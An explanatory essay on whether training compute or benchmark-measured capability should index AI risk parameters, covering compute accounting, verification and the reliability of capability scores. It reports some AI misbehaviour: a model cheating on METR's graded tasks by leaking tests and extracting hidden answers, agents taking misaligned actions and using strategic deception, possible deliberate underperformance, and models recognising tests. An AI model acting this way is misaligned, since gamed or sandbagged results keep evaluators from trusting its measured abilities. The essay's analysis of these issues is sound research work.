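# Training Compute or Measured Capability as the Index for AI Risk Parameters

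## What it means to index a risk parameter, and the two candidates

A quantitative AI risk model estimates how much harm an AI system may cause over some period, such as the yearly cost of cyberattacks that criminals carry out with its help. Engineers have long made similar estimates for nuclear power stations and aircraft. Estimating risk is harder for AI because developers replace their systems quickly, and several numbers in the calculation change with each replacement. Analysts therefore look for a property of AI systems that lets them recalculate those numbers for every new release. The two main candidates are training compute, which is the amount of arithmetic a developer uses to make the system, and measured capability, which is how well the system does on tests.

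An AI model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that computes with them. During training, a computer feeds the model data and adjusts the weights. Inference is the later use of the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Both consist of arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step, such as multiplying two real numbers. (FLOPS is a measure of speed, in operations per second.) A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, so that researchers can give different models the same test.

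### Risk parameters, and why they go out of date

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk as the product of three terms: how often a chain of events starts, how likely it is to run to its end, and how much harm follows if it does. For deliberate misuse, it splits the first term into the number of people or groups who would try and the number of attempts each makes per year. An AI system can change any of these numbers. A risk parameter is a number in such a model that depends on the AI system.

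Some risk parameters are probabilities that an attempt at a harmful task succeeds, such as the probability that a criminal group with full access to a model develops working malware. Others, called propensities, are rates at which a model itself attempts an unwanted act when it has the opportunity, such as how often an agent (a model that acts through software tools) deletes files that nobody told it to touch. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, makes the same distinction between capabilities, which are the tasks a model can complete, and propensities, which are the behaviours it may show while completing them.

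A value measured on one model is a poor guide to its successor. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) reports that ten model variants, working as agents with a choice of six tools, took misaligned actions at rates from 22% to 98%. Reasoning versions, which work through a problem at length before they answer, turned to strategic deception much less often than the standard versions of the same models, but their rate of direct misalignment rose to around 80%.

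Success probabilities go out of date because models improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the capability of leading models grows each year by about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, two models that OpenAI released in 2025. Murray and colleagues considered basing their parameters on sessions in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, and on trials in which people attempt a task with and without AI help. They judged these the most comprehensive sources but did not use them, because they are expensive and because the evidence applies to one model and "quickly becomes obsolete".

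Indexing a risk parameter means expressing it as a function of another variable, the index. The analyst estimates this function once, and then needs only a new model's value on the index to estimate the parameter for that model. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks as the index. They ask experts how probable an event would be if a model could solve every task up to a given difficulty, and interpolate between the answers.

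### Why a good threshold can be a bad index

Much of the writing on training compute concerns thresholds, fixed values above which some duty or safeguard applies. For example, US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report the results of their safety tests to the government if they used more than 10^26 operations to train a model.

A compute threshold for deciding which AI models deserve a closer look is good enough if most of the models that deserve one lie above it and most harmless ones lie below it. Suppose every AI model were twice as likely to succeed at some attack as regulators had believed. The regulators might want to lower the threshold, but the more dangerous models would still be the ones above it. A risk model that used compute as its index, however, would have underestimated the expected harm from every AI model by half. An index needs calibration, so the analyst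 has to know the value of the risk parameter at some point on the index and how fast it changes from there. Evidence that compute sorts AI models tolerably well does not show that anyone can use it to estimate a probability.

Advocates of compute thresholds mostly claim only that compute can identify which models need closer scrutiny. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the thresholds as an "initial filter" that should trigger notification and testing, and argue that the test results should determine which safeguards a model needs. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which sorts systems into safety tiers, uses compute to set "a floor, not a ceiling", so a large training run can move a system into a stricter tier, but a small one cannot exempt it from a tier that its test results call for.

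### From compute to capability to risk

Two equations show how the candidates are related. Let p be the risk parameter and C the model's score on a capability index, a single number computed from many benchmarks. The first link runs from capability to risk:

logit p = a + bC

Here logit p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. Making the log-odds linear in C keeps p below 100%, which a straight line for p itself would eventually exceed. Each additional point of C adds b to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^b. The constant a sets the level of the log-odds and is lower for harder tasks.

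The form comes from the statistics of testing. Ho and colleagues model a benchmark score as an S-shaped (logistic) function of a benchmark-specific slope times the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Taking the logit of both sides gives the equation above, with b equal to the slope and a equal to minus the slope times the difficulty. The first link therefore treats a harmful task in the world as another benchmark, which is a considerable assumption. It also assumes that a single number can capture what a model is able to do, which Ho and colleagues call false but adopt for simplicity. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains.

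The size of b can be interpreted only relative to the scale of C. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of research and development tasks in computer science, scales its index at ten points per unit of log-odds, so b is 0.1 per point. An index with a different scale would have a different b for the same models and tasks.

In principle, propensities fit the same form. *Propensity Inference* (2026) uses logistic regression to estimate how features of a situation, such as a conflict between goals, change the odds that a model does something unsanctioned. It studies these relative effects rather than absolute rates, and it found that goal conflict had a larger effect on more capable models. So a propensity may not have a single a and b that hold across situations, and the equation does not require b to be positive.

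The second link runs from training compute to capability:

C = α + β log10 F + γt + u

F is training compute in FLOP, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The coefficient β is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds at a fixed date. The coefficient γ is the number of points that a year adds at fixed compute, as developers learn to train more efficiently (algorithmic progress). The residual u is whatever sets a model apart from the average model of the same compute and date, such as better data or unusually thorough refinement after the main training run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), improvements in capability increasingly come from this later refinement.

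Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted an equation of nearly this shape to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took the log-odds of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of language models, and regressed it on the logarithm of training compute, the release period and the developer. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. Even after allowing for all three variables, a model at the 90th percentile turned compute into test performance 41 times as efficiently as a model at the 10th. On their slope, that factor of 41, or about 1.6 tenfold steps, corresponds to 1.3 in log-odds.

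Substituting the second link into the first gives the risk parameter as a function of compute:

logit p = (a + bα) + bβ log10 F + bγt + bu

An analyst who uses F alone keeps the first two terms and drops the others. Dropping bγt means that a curve fitted in one year runs too low in the next, because the log-odds at any given compute rise by bγ a year. Equivalently, the compute that corresponds to a fixed p shrinks each year by a factor of 10^(γ/β), whatever the value of b. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this kind of erosion the most widely discussed structural threat to governance by compute. Dropping bu leaves models of the same compute and date spread over a range of values of p. An analyst who knows γ and the time elapsed can correct for the drift, but can learn a particular model's residual u only by testing that model.

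An index on C avoids both problems because C already includes γt and u, but it depends on the first link having no drift or residual of its own.

### A running example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains a model on 10^26 FLOP in year 0. The model has C = 150, and a single attempt at some harmful task with its help succeeds with probability p = 2%. For comparison, *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the ECI scale. The slopes are b = 0.2 per point and β = 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the model is average for its compute and date, so u = 0. The logit of 2% is −3.89, so a = −3.89 − 0.2 × 150 = −33.89. The other constant is α = 150 − 10 × 26 = −110.

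| Training compute in year 0, with u = 0 | C | Odds of success | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 140 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 150 | 0.020 | 2% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 160 | 0.15 | 13% |
| 10^28 FLOP | 170 | 1.1 | 53% |

Each tenfold increase in training compute adds 2 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. If the developer's next model uses 10^27 FLOP and the analyst reuses the old 2%, the risk model predicts two successes in a hundred attempts instead of thirteen.

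The residual matters about as much. Suppose the models in the example differ in efficiency as widely as those of Mertens and colleagues, by a factor of 41. That difference is worth 16 points, or eight on either side of the average. Two models from year 0, each trained with 10^26 FLOP, could then score 142 and 158, with success probabilities of 0.4% and 9%. An index on compute alone would assign both 2%. The spread comes from a single benchmark and may be wider or narrower for a harmful task, so the calculation gives only a rough size for the residual's effect. The example doesn't set a value for γ, which depends on evidence about how fast training becomes more efficient.

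### The two arguments

Researchers disagree about how far to rely on compute. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some favour compute thresholds if regulators design them well, some would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and some would use them only alongside measures closer to the harm. It describes a trade-off between how well a metric predicts risk and how easy it is to measure.

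The argument for training compute as the index has four premises, which correspond to features that Heim and Koessler list in its favour:

1. Training compute is known before training. Large runs cost millions of dollars, and developers plan them in detail.
2. Outsiders can verify it. A company that rents out the computers can check how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or its data.
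3. It tracks capability. In the equations, β log10 F dominates, and γt and u are small or predictable.
4. Capability tracks hazard. The first link holds, with a positive b that analysts can estimate.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests for dangerous capabilities miss failures nobody thought to test for, whereas counting operations requires no advance list of dangers. The argument's weak points are its third and fourth premises. Heim and Koessler themselves grant that the correlations from compute through capability to risk are all imperfect, and they call compute a "very crude proxy". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that compute can be measured early and checked by outsiders, but advises against using it alone, partly because it doesn't account for how widely people adopt a model. That objection is fair, but it applies equally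 to test scores.

The argument for measured capability has three premises:

1. It is closer to the hazard. One uncertain link separates C from p, where two separate F from p.
2. Equal scores mean equal risk, however the model was made. A model that reaches C = 150 by imitating a stronger one has the same p as a model that reaches it through 10^26 FLOP of training.
3. Testers can measure it truthfully and in time. The score reflects what the model can do, and it arrives before the decision that depends on it.

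Heim and Koessler accept that capability is closer to risk than training compute is, but doubt that anyone can yet measure it well enough or early enough. Testing can't start until there is a model to test, small changes in the wording of a question can shift the results, and a developer or a deceptive model may deliberately lower the scores. The premise about equal scores allows a value estimated for one model to be applied to the next. If the premise fails for some class of models, researchers would have to estimate a and b again for that class, using evidence about the same models whose risk the index was supposed to predict.

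## Training compute: what is counted, when it is known and who can check it

The case for using training compute, F, as an index rests partly on the assumptions that developers know F before they train and that outsiders can verify it. Whether these assumptions hold depends on how an analyst calculates F and which operations the analyst includes.

### Two ways to calculate it

Analysts can work out training compute from the model's design or the machines that trained it. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model released in 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published its size, the amount of training text and the hardware used.

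The design-based method counts the arithmetic for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. The computer first runs the token forward through the model to get a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a parameter is one of the model's weights). It then works backward to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. For N parameters and D tokens,

F ≈ 6 × N × D

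Meta trained 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, so

F ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula leaves out the operations that relate tokens to one another, which increase with the length of the training passages. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) compares the result with a detailed calculation that includes these operations and gives 4.06 × 10^25. The gap is only about 6% because Meta used passages of about 8,000 tokens for most of the training. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for these models N is the number used per token.

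The hardware-based method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

F = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they often wait for data or for one another's results. Meta used 16,384 H100s, a chip made by Nvidia. The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), puts the H100's peak speed at 989 trillion operations per second. Utilisation in language-model training typically lies between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues. At 40%, 16,000 of these chips would perform

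16,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP per second

At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 operations take about 6 million seconds, or 70 days.

Across 23 pairs of estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. In the running example, a difference of that size moves the success probability from 2% to 2.7%, while differences in developers' efficiency could put it anywhere from 0.4% to 9%. For a well-documented model, measurement error in F is therefore one of the smaller problems with using compute as an index.

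### When developers know the figure

A developer's knowledge of F improves in stages. Erben and colleagues reconstruct a typical schedule, partly from informal conversations with employees of AI companies. When a developer plans its computing infrastructure, three to twelve months before training, it knows the most compute it could use but little about how much it will use. Two to six weeks before training, it settles the design using small trial runs. It has a reliable estimate once it commits its chips, in the last few weeks before training. The run then takes two to six months, so the developer has this estimate months before anyone can test the finished model.

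The European Commission asks developers to estimate total training compute before the large training run begins, but developers can extend a run beyond what they planned. A developer whose estimate falls below the legal threshold must therefore keep monitoring its compute use during the run and for the rest of the model's life. If developers update their models continuously, as Erben and colleagues expect some to do, F becomes a running total with no natural end point.

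Whether to count the later stages of training is less settled. After the main run, called pre-training, developers usually fine-tune the model on selected examples, and many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting pre-training alone, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute and the research linking compute to performance had measured only pre-training. A study published a year later by Erben and colleagues, including Heim, counts the later stages too. It reports that they used about 20% of the compute for training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

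Adding these operations to the total is easy but barely changes the index. If later stages make up 20% of the compute, including them raises log10 F by 0.1, which in the running example lifts the success probability from 2% to 2.4%. But Heim and Koessler cite estimates from 2023 that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, which in the running example would raise the probability from 2% to between 8% and 22%. An operation used for refinement evidently adds a different amount of capability than one used for pre-training, so using a single slope β for both will give misleading results.

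Reinforcement learning also complicates the count itself, because the model uses compute to produce attempts before it can learn from them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11. Counting only the operations that update the weights would miss more than 99% of that work. The formula 6 × N × D also leaves out the compute used to generate attempts if D includes only the tokens on which the model trains, whereas the hardware-based method counts everything the chips did.

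### What the European Commission counts

The European Commission wrote its guidelines to explain how it will apply the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. They don't bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Its general rule is to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with these results:

| Computation spent on | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other steps that update the model's weights | Yes |
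| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Evaluating the model or probing it for weaknesses | No |
| Failed or exploratory experiments that help only by teaching the staff something | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning | No |
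| Training the teacher from which a distilled model learns | No |

If a developer uses an AI model to generate 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts as training compute. The Commission applies this broad definition when it decides whether a model has crossed the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. For less powerful general-purpose models, it counts only operations that contribute directly to updating the weights, so "training compute" has two meanings in its guidelines.

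Leaving out failed experiments makes sense for a legal threshold, since developers would otherwise have to add up years of research. But it affects the index, because two developers may use 10^26 FLOP on their final runs after very different amounts of research, and the one that learned more beforehand will probably get the better model. Its advantage appears in the residual u, or in the time trend γt once other developers have learned the same lessons.

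Erben and colleagues propose somewhat different rules. They would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models, even if the data is private, because its value doesn't depend on the model in training. The rules differ more when a developer combines existing models. For a mixture of experts built from ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the compute of the largest component, 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission counts the training of all ten models, which gives 10^26 FLOP. In the running example, the success probability is 0.3% under the first rule and 2% under the second. An analyst therefore has to apply the same counting rule to a new model as to the models used to fit the curve.

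The European Commission accepts either method of calculation if the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. Developers report the result to two significant figures and document their assumptions.

A separate rule covers companies that modify someone else's model. As an indicative criterion, the Commission treats the modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is one third of 10^25 FLOP for an original model that counts as having systemic risk and one third of 10^23 FLOP for one that doesn't. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications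 currently reach the threshold.

The one-third rule determines who has which legal duties, but it would be a poor guide to when a risk parameter needs a new value. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that used about 2% of its original training compute, far less than a third. That is a gain of 0.95 in log-odds, more than the 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues found for a tenfold increase in compute on a different test. Such gains may be confined to the skill the developer trained, but a harmful task can also depend on one skill.

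### What outsiders can verify

Regulators have so far relied on developers' own figures for training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and finds that none of the three has an independent technical means of checking the reported figures. Several kinds of evidence could help, but most show how much computing a company could do, or did in total, while an index needs the amount used to train one model.

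Chip inventories give an upper limit on the compute a developer could have used for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Governments could start such inspections immediately if they had access to the sites. The limit may be very loose, however. Erben and colleagues report that Meta has announced acquiring 350,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B in a little over three days, so the number of chips a company owns is almost no guide to the compute used for a particular model.

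Power meters can show that a data centre is heavily used, and an inspector can roughly estimate the number of operations performed from the energy consumed. Training BLOOM, an open language model, consumed about 3,600 kWh a day, an average of 150 kW. But climate simulations and financial modelling also draw a lot of power, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power-based detection mistakes other work for AI training.

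Cloud companies have better records. They already log the type and number of chips, the hours of use and the network connections between machines in order to bill customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable now. It also reports that software can use them, together with measurements of chip activity, to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested how well the method works when a customer doesn't want it to. A provider's records also cover only its own machines, and they are weaker as independent evidence when the provider and the developer belong to the same group. Erben and colleagues point out that European regulators face a further difficulty because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

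Even perfect cloud records would not isolate F from a customer's total compute, because the customer may use the same chips for failed experiments, evaluations and serving users, none of which belongs in the count. Erben and colleagues therefore describe estimates from cloud data as an upper bound on the size of a training run. Heim and Koessler consider the privacy of such checks an advantage, but it also limits what they can measure, because separating one model's training from everything else requires details that only the developer has.

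Counters built into the chips would measure operations directly. H100s already contain some, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and they offer little protection against tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would then take another four years for enough chips to have them.

The remaining way to check training compute is through the developers' own logs. Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme in which a data centre records what its chips do, and a verifier reruns some of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. The operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Rerunning the jobs requires a data centre that both sides trust with confidential code, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

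*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a similar audit to verify that companies have moved compute away from research that makes AI more capable. Each company would log all its workloads in GPU-hours (one AI chip used for one hour), along with the user, chip type and time. It would convert different chips to a common unit, sort the workloads by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to mislead the auditor. They claim that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then.

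The 6% is a projection for a proposed scheme, and it assumes that the logs cover all of a company's compute and that auditors can tell capability research from other work. Dean and Larsen concede that this distinction is hard to define precisely. The figure also applies to how a company divides its GPU-hours. To get F for one model, an auditor would have to assign hours to that model and multiply them by peak speed and utilisation, which adds error.

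In the meantime, regulators can take the simpler step of having developers report both the design-based and the hardware-based estimate, as Erben and colleagues recommend. A large discrepancy between the two would reveal a mistake or a careless falsehood, although a developer could still submit false figures that agree. Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This is less convincing because, given the spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found, an honest and skilful developer could easily look like one that had under-reported. It also infers compute from capability, which defeats the purpose if the analyst wanted to use compute to predict capability.

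### How uncertain outside estimates are

The error in an outside estimate of training compute depends mainly on what the developer has published. It may be only a few per cent when the parameter and token counts are known, as they are for Llama 3.1 405B. If only the chips and the training time are known, utilisation could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, so the highest plausible estimate is at least three times the lowest.

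Estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are less precise because less is known about its training. Erben and colleagues repeat a report that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 A100s, an earlier Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. They also say that training runs for leading models usually last two to four months. An analyst who knew only this would get about 8 × 10^24 FLOP by assuming two months at 20% utilisation, and about 5 × 10^25 by assuming four months at 60%. These estimates differ by a factor of six and fall on opposite sides of the EU's threshold of 10^25. In the running example, a factor of six is the difference between a success probability of 2% and one of about 9%. Both estimates also assume that the reported number of chips is correct.

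None of the works cited here estimates the training compute of the closed frontier models of 2026. An analyst placing one of these models on a compute index would have to guess the chips, duration and utilisation, as well as how much reinforcement learning and synthetic data the developer used.

### Training spread over many sites

Much of the case for verification assumes that large training runs happen in a few large, conspicuous data centres. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an autumn 2024 essay, questions that assumption. In decentralised training, a developer trains one model in several data centres at once, so no single site shows the full size of the run. The essay argues that almost everyone in the field has a reason to make this work, because large companies struggle to find enough electricity in one place, and universities and start-ups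 could pool the few chips they have.

The same essay explains that training across sites is difficult because they have to exchange constantly changing weights and keep them synchronised, and the speed of light limits how quickly signals can travel between them. The author did not know whether the technique would work across data centres with different owners or different types of chip, and thought it unlikely that training would ever spread to millions of home computers.

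Decentralised training doesn't change F. The developer still knows the number of parameters (N) and tokens (D), and 6 × N × D gives the same result wherever the chips are. The objection therefore applies to outside verification but not to a risk model that a developer runs on its own figures.

Scher and Thiergart reply that governments should track chips rather than look for data centres. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, so governments could record the chips as they leave the factory and then follow them, even if they are spread across many buildings. Scher and Thiergart expect most large runs to stay in a few big data centres as long as no agreement forbids such runs. If an agreement did forbid them, they think inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

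## Measured capability: what a score is and when it can be trusted

The case for using measured capability as an index assumes that testers can measure it accurately. But a capability score describes a model's behaviour, which can vary greatly with the software around the model, the scoring rules and whether the model recognises that it is taking a test.

### Three quantities called capability

Writers on AI risk use the word "capability" for three different measurements. The simplest is a score on one benchmark, such as the share of problems a model solves on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. A single benchmark separates models only over a limited range, which limits its use as an index. Ho and colleagues note that the first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although the second was much more capable. Strong models from 2025 would probably all get close to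 full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

A capability index, C in the earlier equations, draws on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks used for the ECI, which covers 264 models.

A test of one hazardous capability is closer to the risk parameter p than a general index is, but it covers only one kind of hazard, and such tests saturate too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces the company's 2026 flagship model, reports a score of 100% on the security test ExploitBench. The programmer Simon Willison compares this with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. On ExploitGym, another security test, he gives 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for Sol. The log-odds of a 100% score are infinite, so Astra's ExploitBench result shows only that its capability is well above the difficulty of the test.

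### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The index uses the logistic function of Ho and colleagues. With D for a benchmark's difficulty and s for its slope, a model of capability C has an expected score of

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes as C moves away from D.

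Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. For a model with C = 150, the formula gives

WeirdML: 0.08 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.37, so the expected score is 59%

ARC-AGI: 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.97, so the expected score is 72%

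In practice the calculation runs the other way, because testers observe the scores and want to know C. Rearranging the formula gives

C = D + logit(score) / s

A model that scores 72% on ARC-AGI therefore has an estimated C of about 150. If the same model scored 70% on WeirdML, that result alone would put C at 156, and the index would fall between the two. ARC-AGI gives the more precise estimate here because its slope is steeper. Five more percentage points on ARC-AGI would raise the estimate by about 1 point, while five more on WeirdML would raise it by about 3. Even a steep benchmark is imprecise near the top of its scale, where an increase from 95% to 99% on ARC-AGI corresponds to 8 points of C.

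Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so the method estimates them together with the capabilities, choosing the values that best reproduce all the observed scores. This works because different models have scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

Benchmark scores alone don't fix the ECI scale, because adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and gives every other model a 90% interval relative to those two. Its *FAQ* explains that new data can shift the values of old models because Epoch AI estimates everything jointly. An analyst who fitted a risk curve to last year's ECI values should refit the curve before adding a model from this year's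 edition.

The index also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their C predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. This is a serious limitation for a risk model, because the index would underrate an AI system trained mainly for computer attacks.

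Errors in benchmarks also lower scores. Epoch AI reports that 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath were faulty. If no answer to a faulty problem counted as correct, a perfect model would score 57%. Epoch AI rescales the scores to correct for this, but it can only correct for known errors.

### The software around the model

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It presents the task, carries out the model's actions and determines how much information the model keeps from one step to the next.

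In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and the score depends on how efficiently the model plays compared with people. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories into summaries.

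| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort, the setting for how much computation the model uses for thinking, made a large difference with the Standard harness but hardly any with the Provider Adapter. The model did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

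At maximum effort, the two harnesses differ by 3.7 in log-odds. If a better harness helped as much with the harmful task in the running example, the success probability would rise from 2% to 46%. Most tasks probably depend less on memory than these games do, so this is likely an extreme case. By comparison, the spread in developers' efficiency raised the probability only to 9%.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same effect before Astra did. It scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's official harness, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this conclusion because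 it recommends its own programming interface as the remedy, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the same conclusion.

Sol gained 1.4 in log-odds, much less than Astra. The two comparisons used different sets of games, so they don't show exactly how the effect varies between models. But they suggest that an analyst can't correct for a weak harness by adding the same amount to every score.

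ARC Prize uses its Standard harness to compare models under identical, minimal conditions, and its Provider Adapter harness to measure what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter score is usually more relevant to a risk estimate, because a criminal who pays for access to the model will use those features too. Epoch AI follows similar reasoning when it takes each model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort.

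Mixing the two kinds of score is worse than choosing either. After Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness and admits to having published the same comparison. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. Placing Astra's 99.9% on a risk curve fitted to Standard scores would attribute the extra 37 percentage points to the model, when they came from the harness.

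### What counts as a success

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures capability as a time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

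The time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but based that judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared.

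These differences are large on the scale of a capability index. According to Epoch AI, 5 points on the ECI corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, 11.3 and 270 hours are 23 points apart, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In the running example, 23 points would raise the success probability from 2% to 67%.

METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring whether a model can complete long software projects honestly. It is less suitable for measuring the risk of computer attacks, because breaking into a grading system takes some of the skills an attacker needs. But counting those break-ins as successes would credit Sol with engineering work it never did. Neither rule gives a score that an analyst could use for both purposes.

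Part of the instability comes from a shortage of long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. If Sol cheated on a few of those, the scoring rule would greatly affect the estimate.

Changing the tasks can change the results even when there is no dispute about cheating. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and new testing software. Its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, although the models themselves had not changed. The ratio of GPT-5's estimate to that of the GPT-4 version that fell most therefore grew by a factor of 3.6. An analyst who had fitted a risk curve to the old figures would have had to re-estimate both its slope and its level.

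### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use could behave differently in the two. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can make this distinction. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to classify them. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it probably came from a benchmark or a live product. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because those that worked well for one sometimes failed with another.

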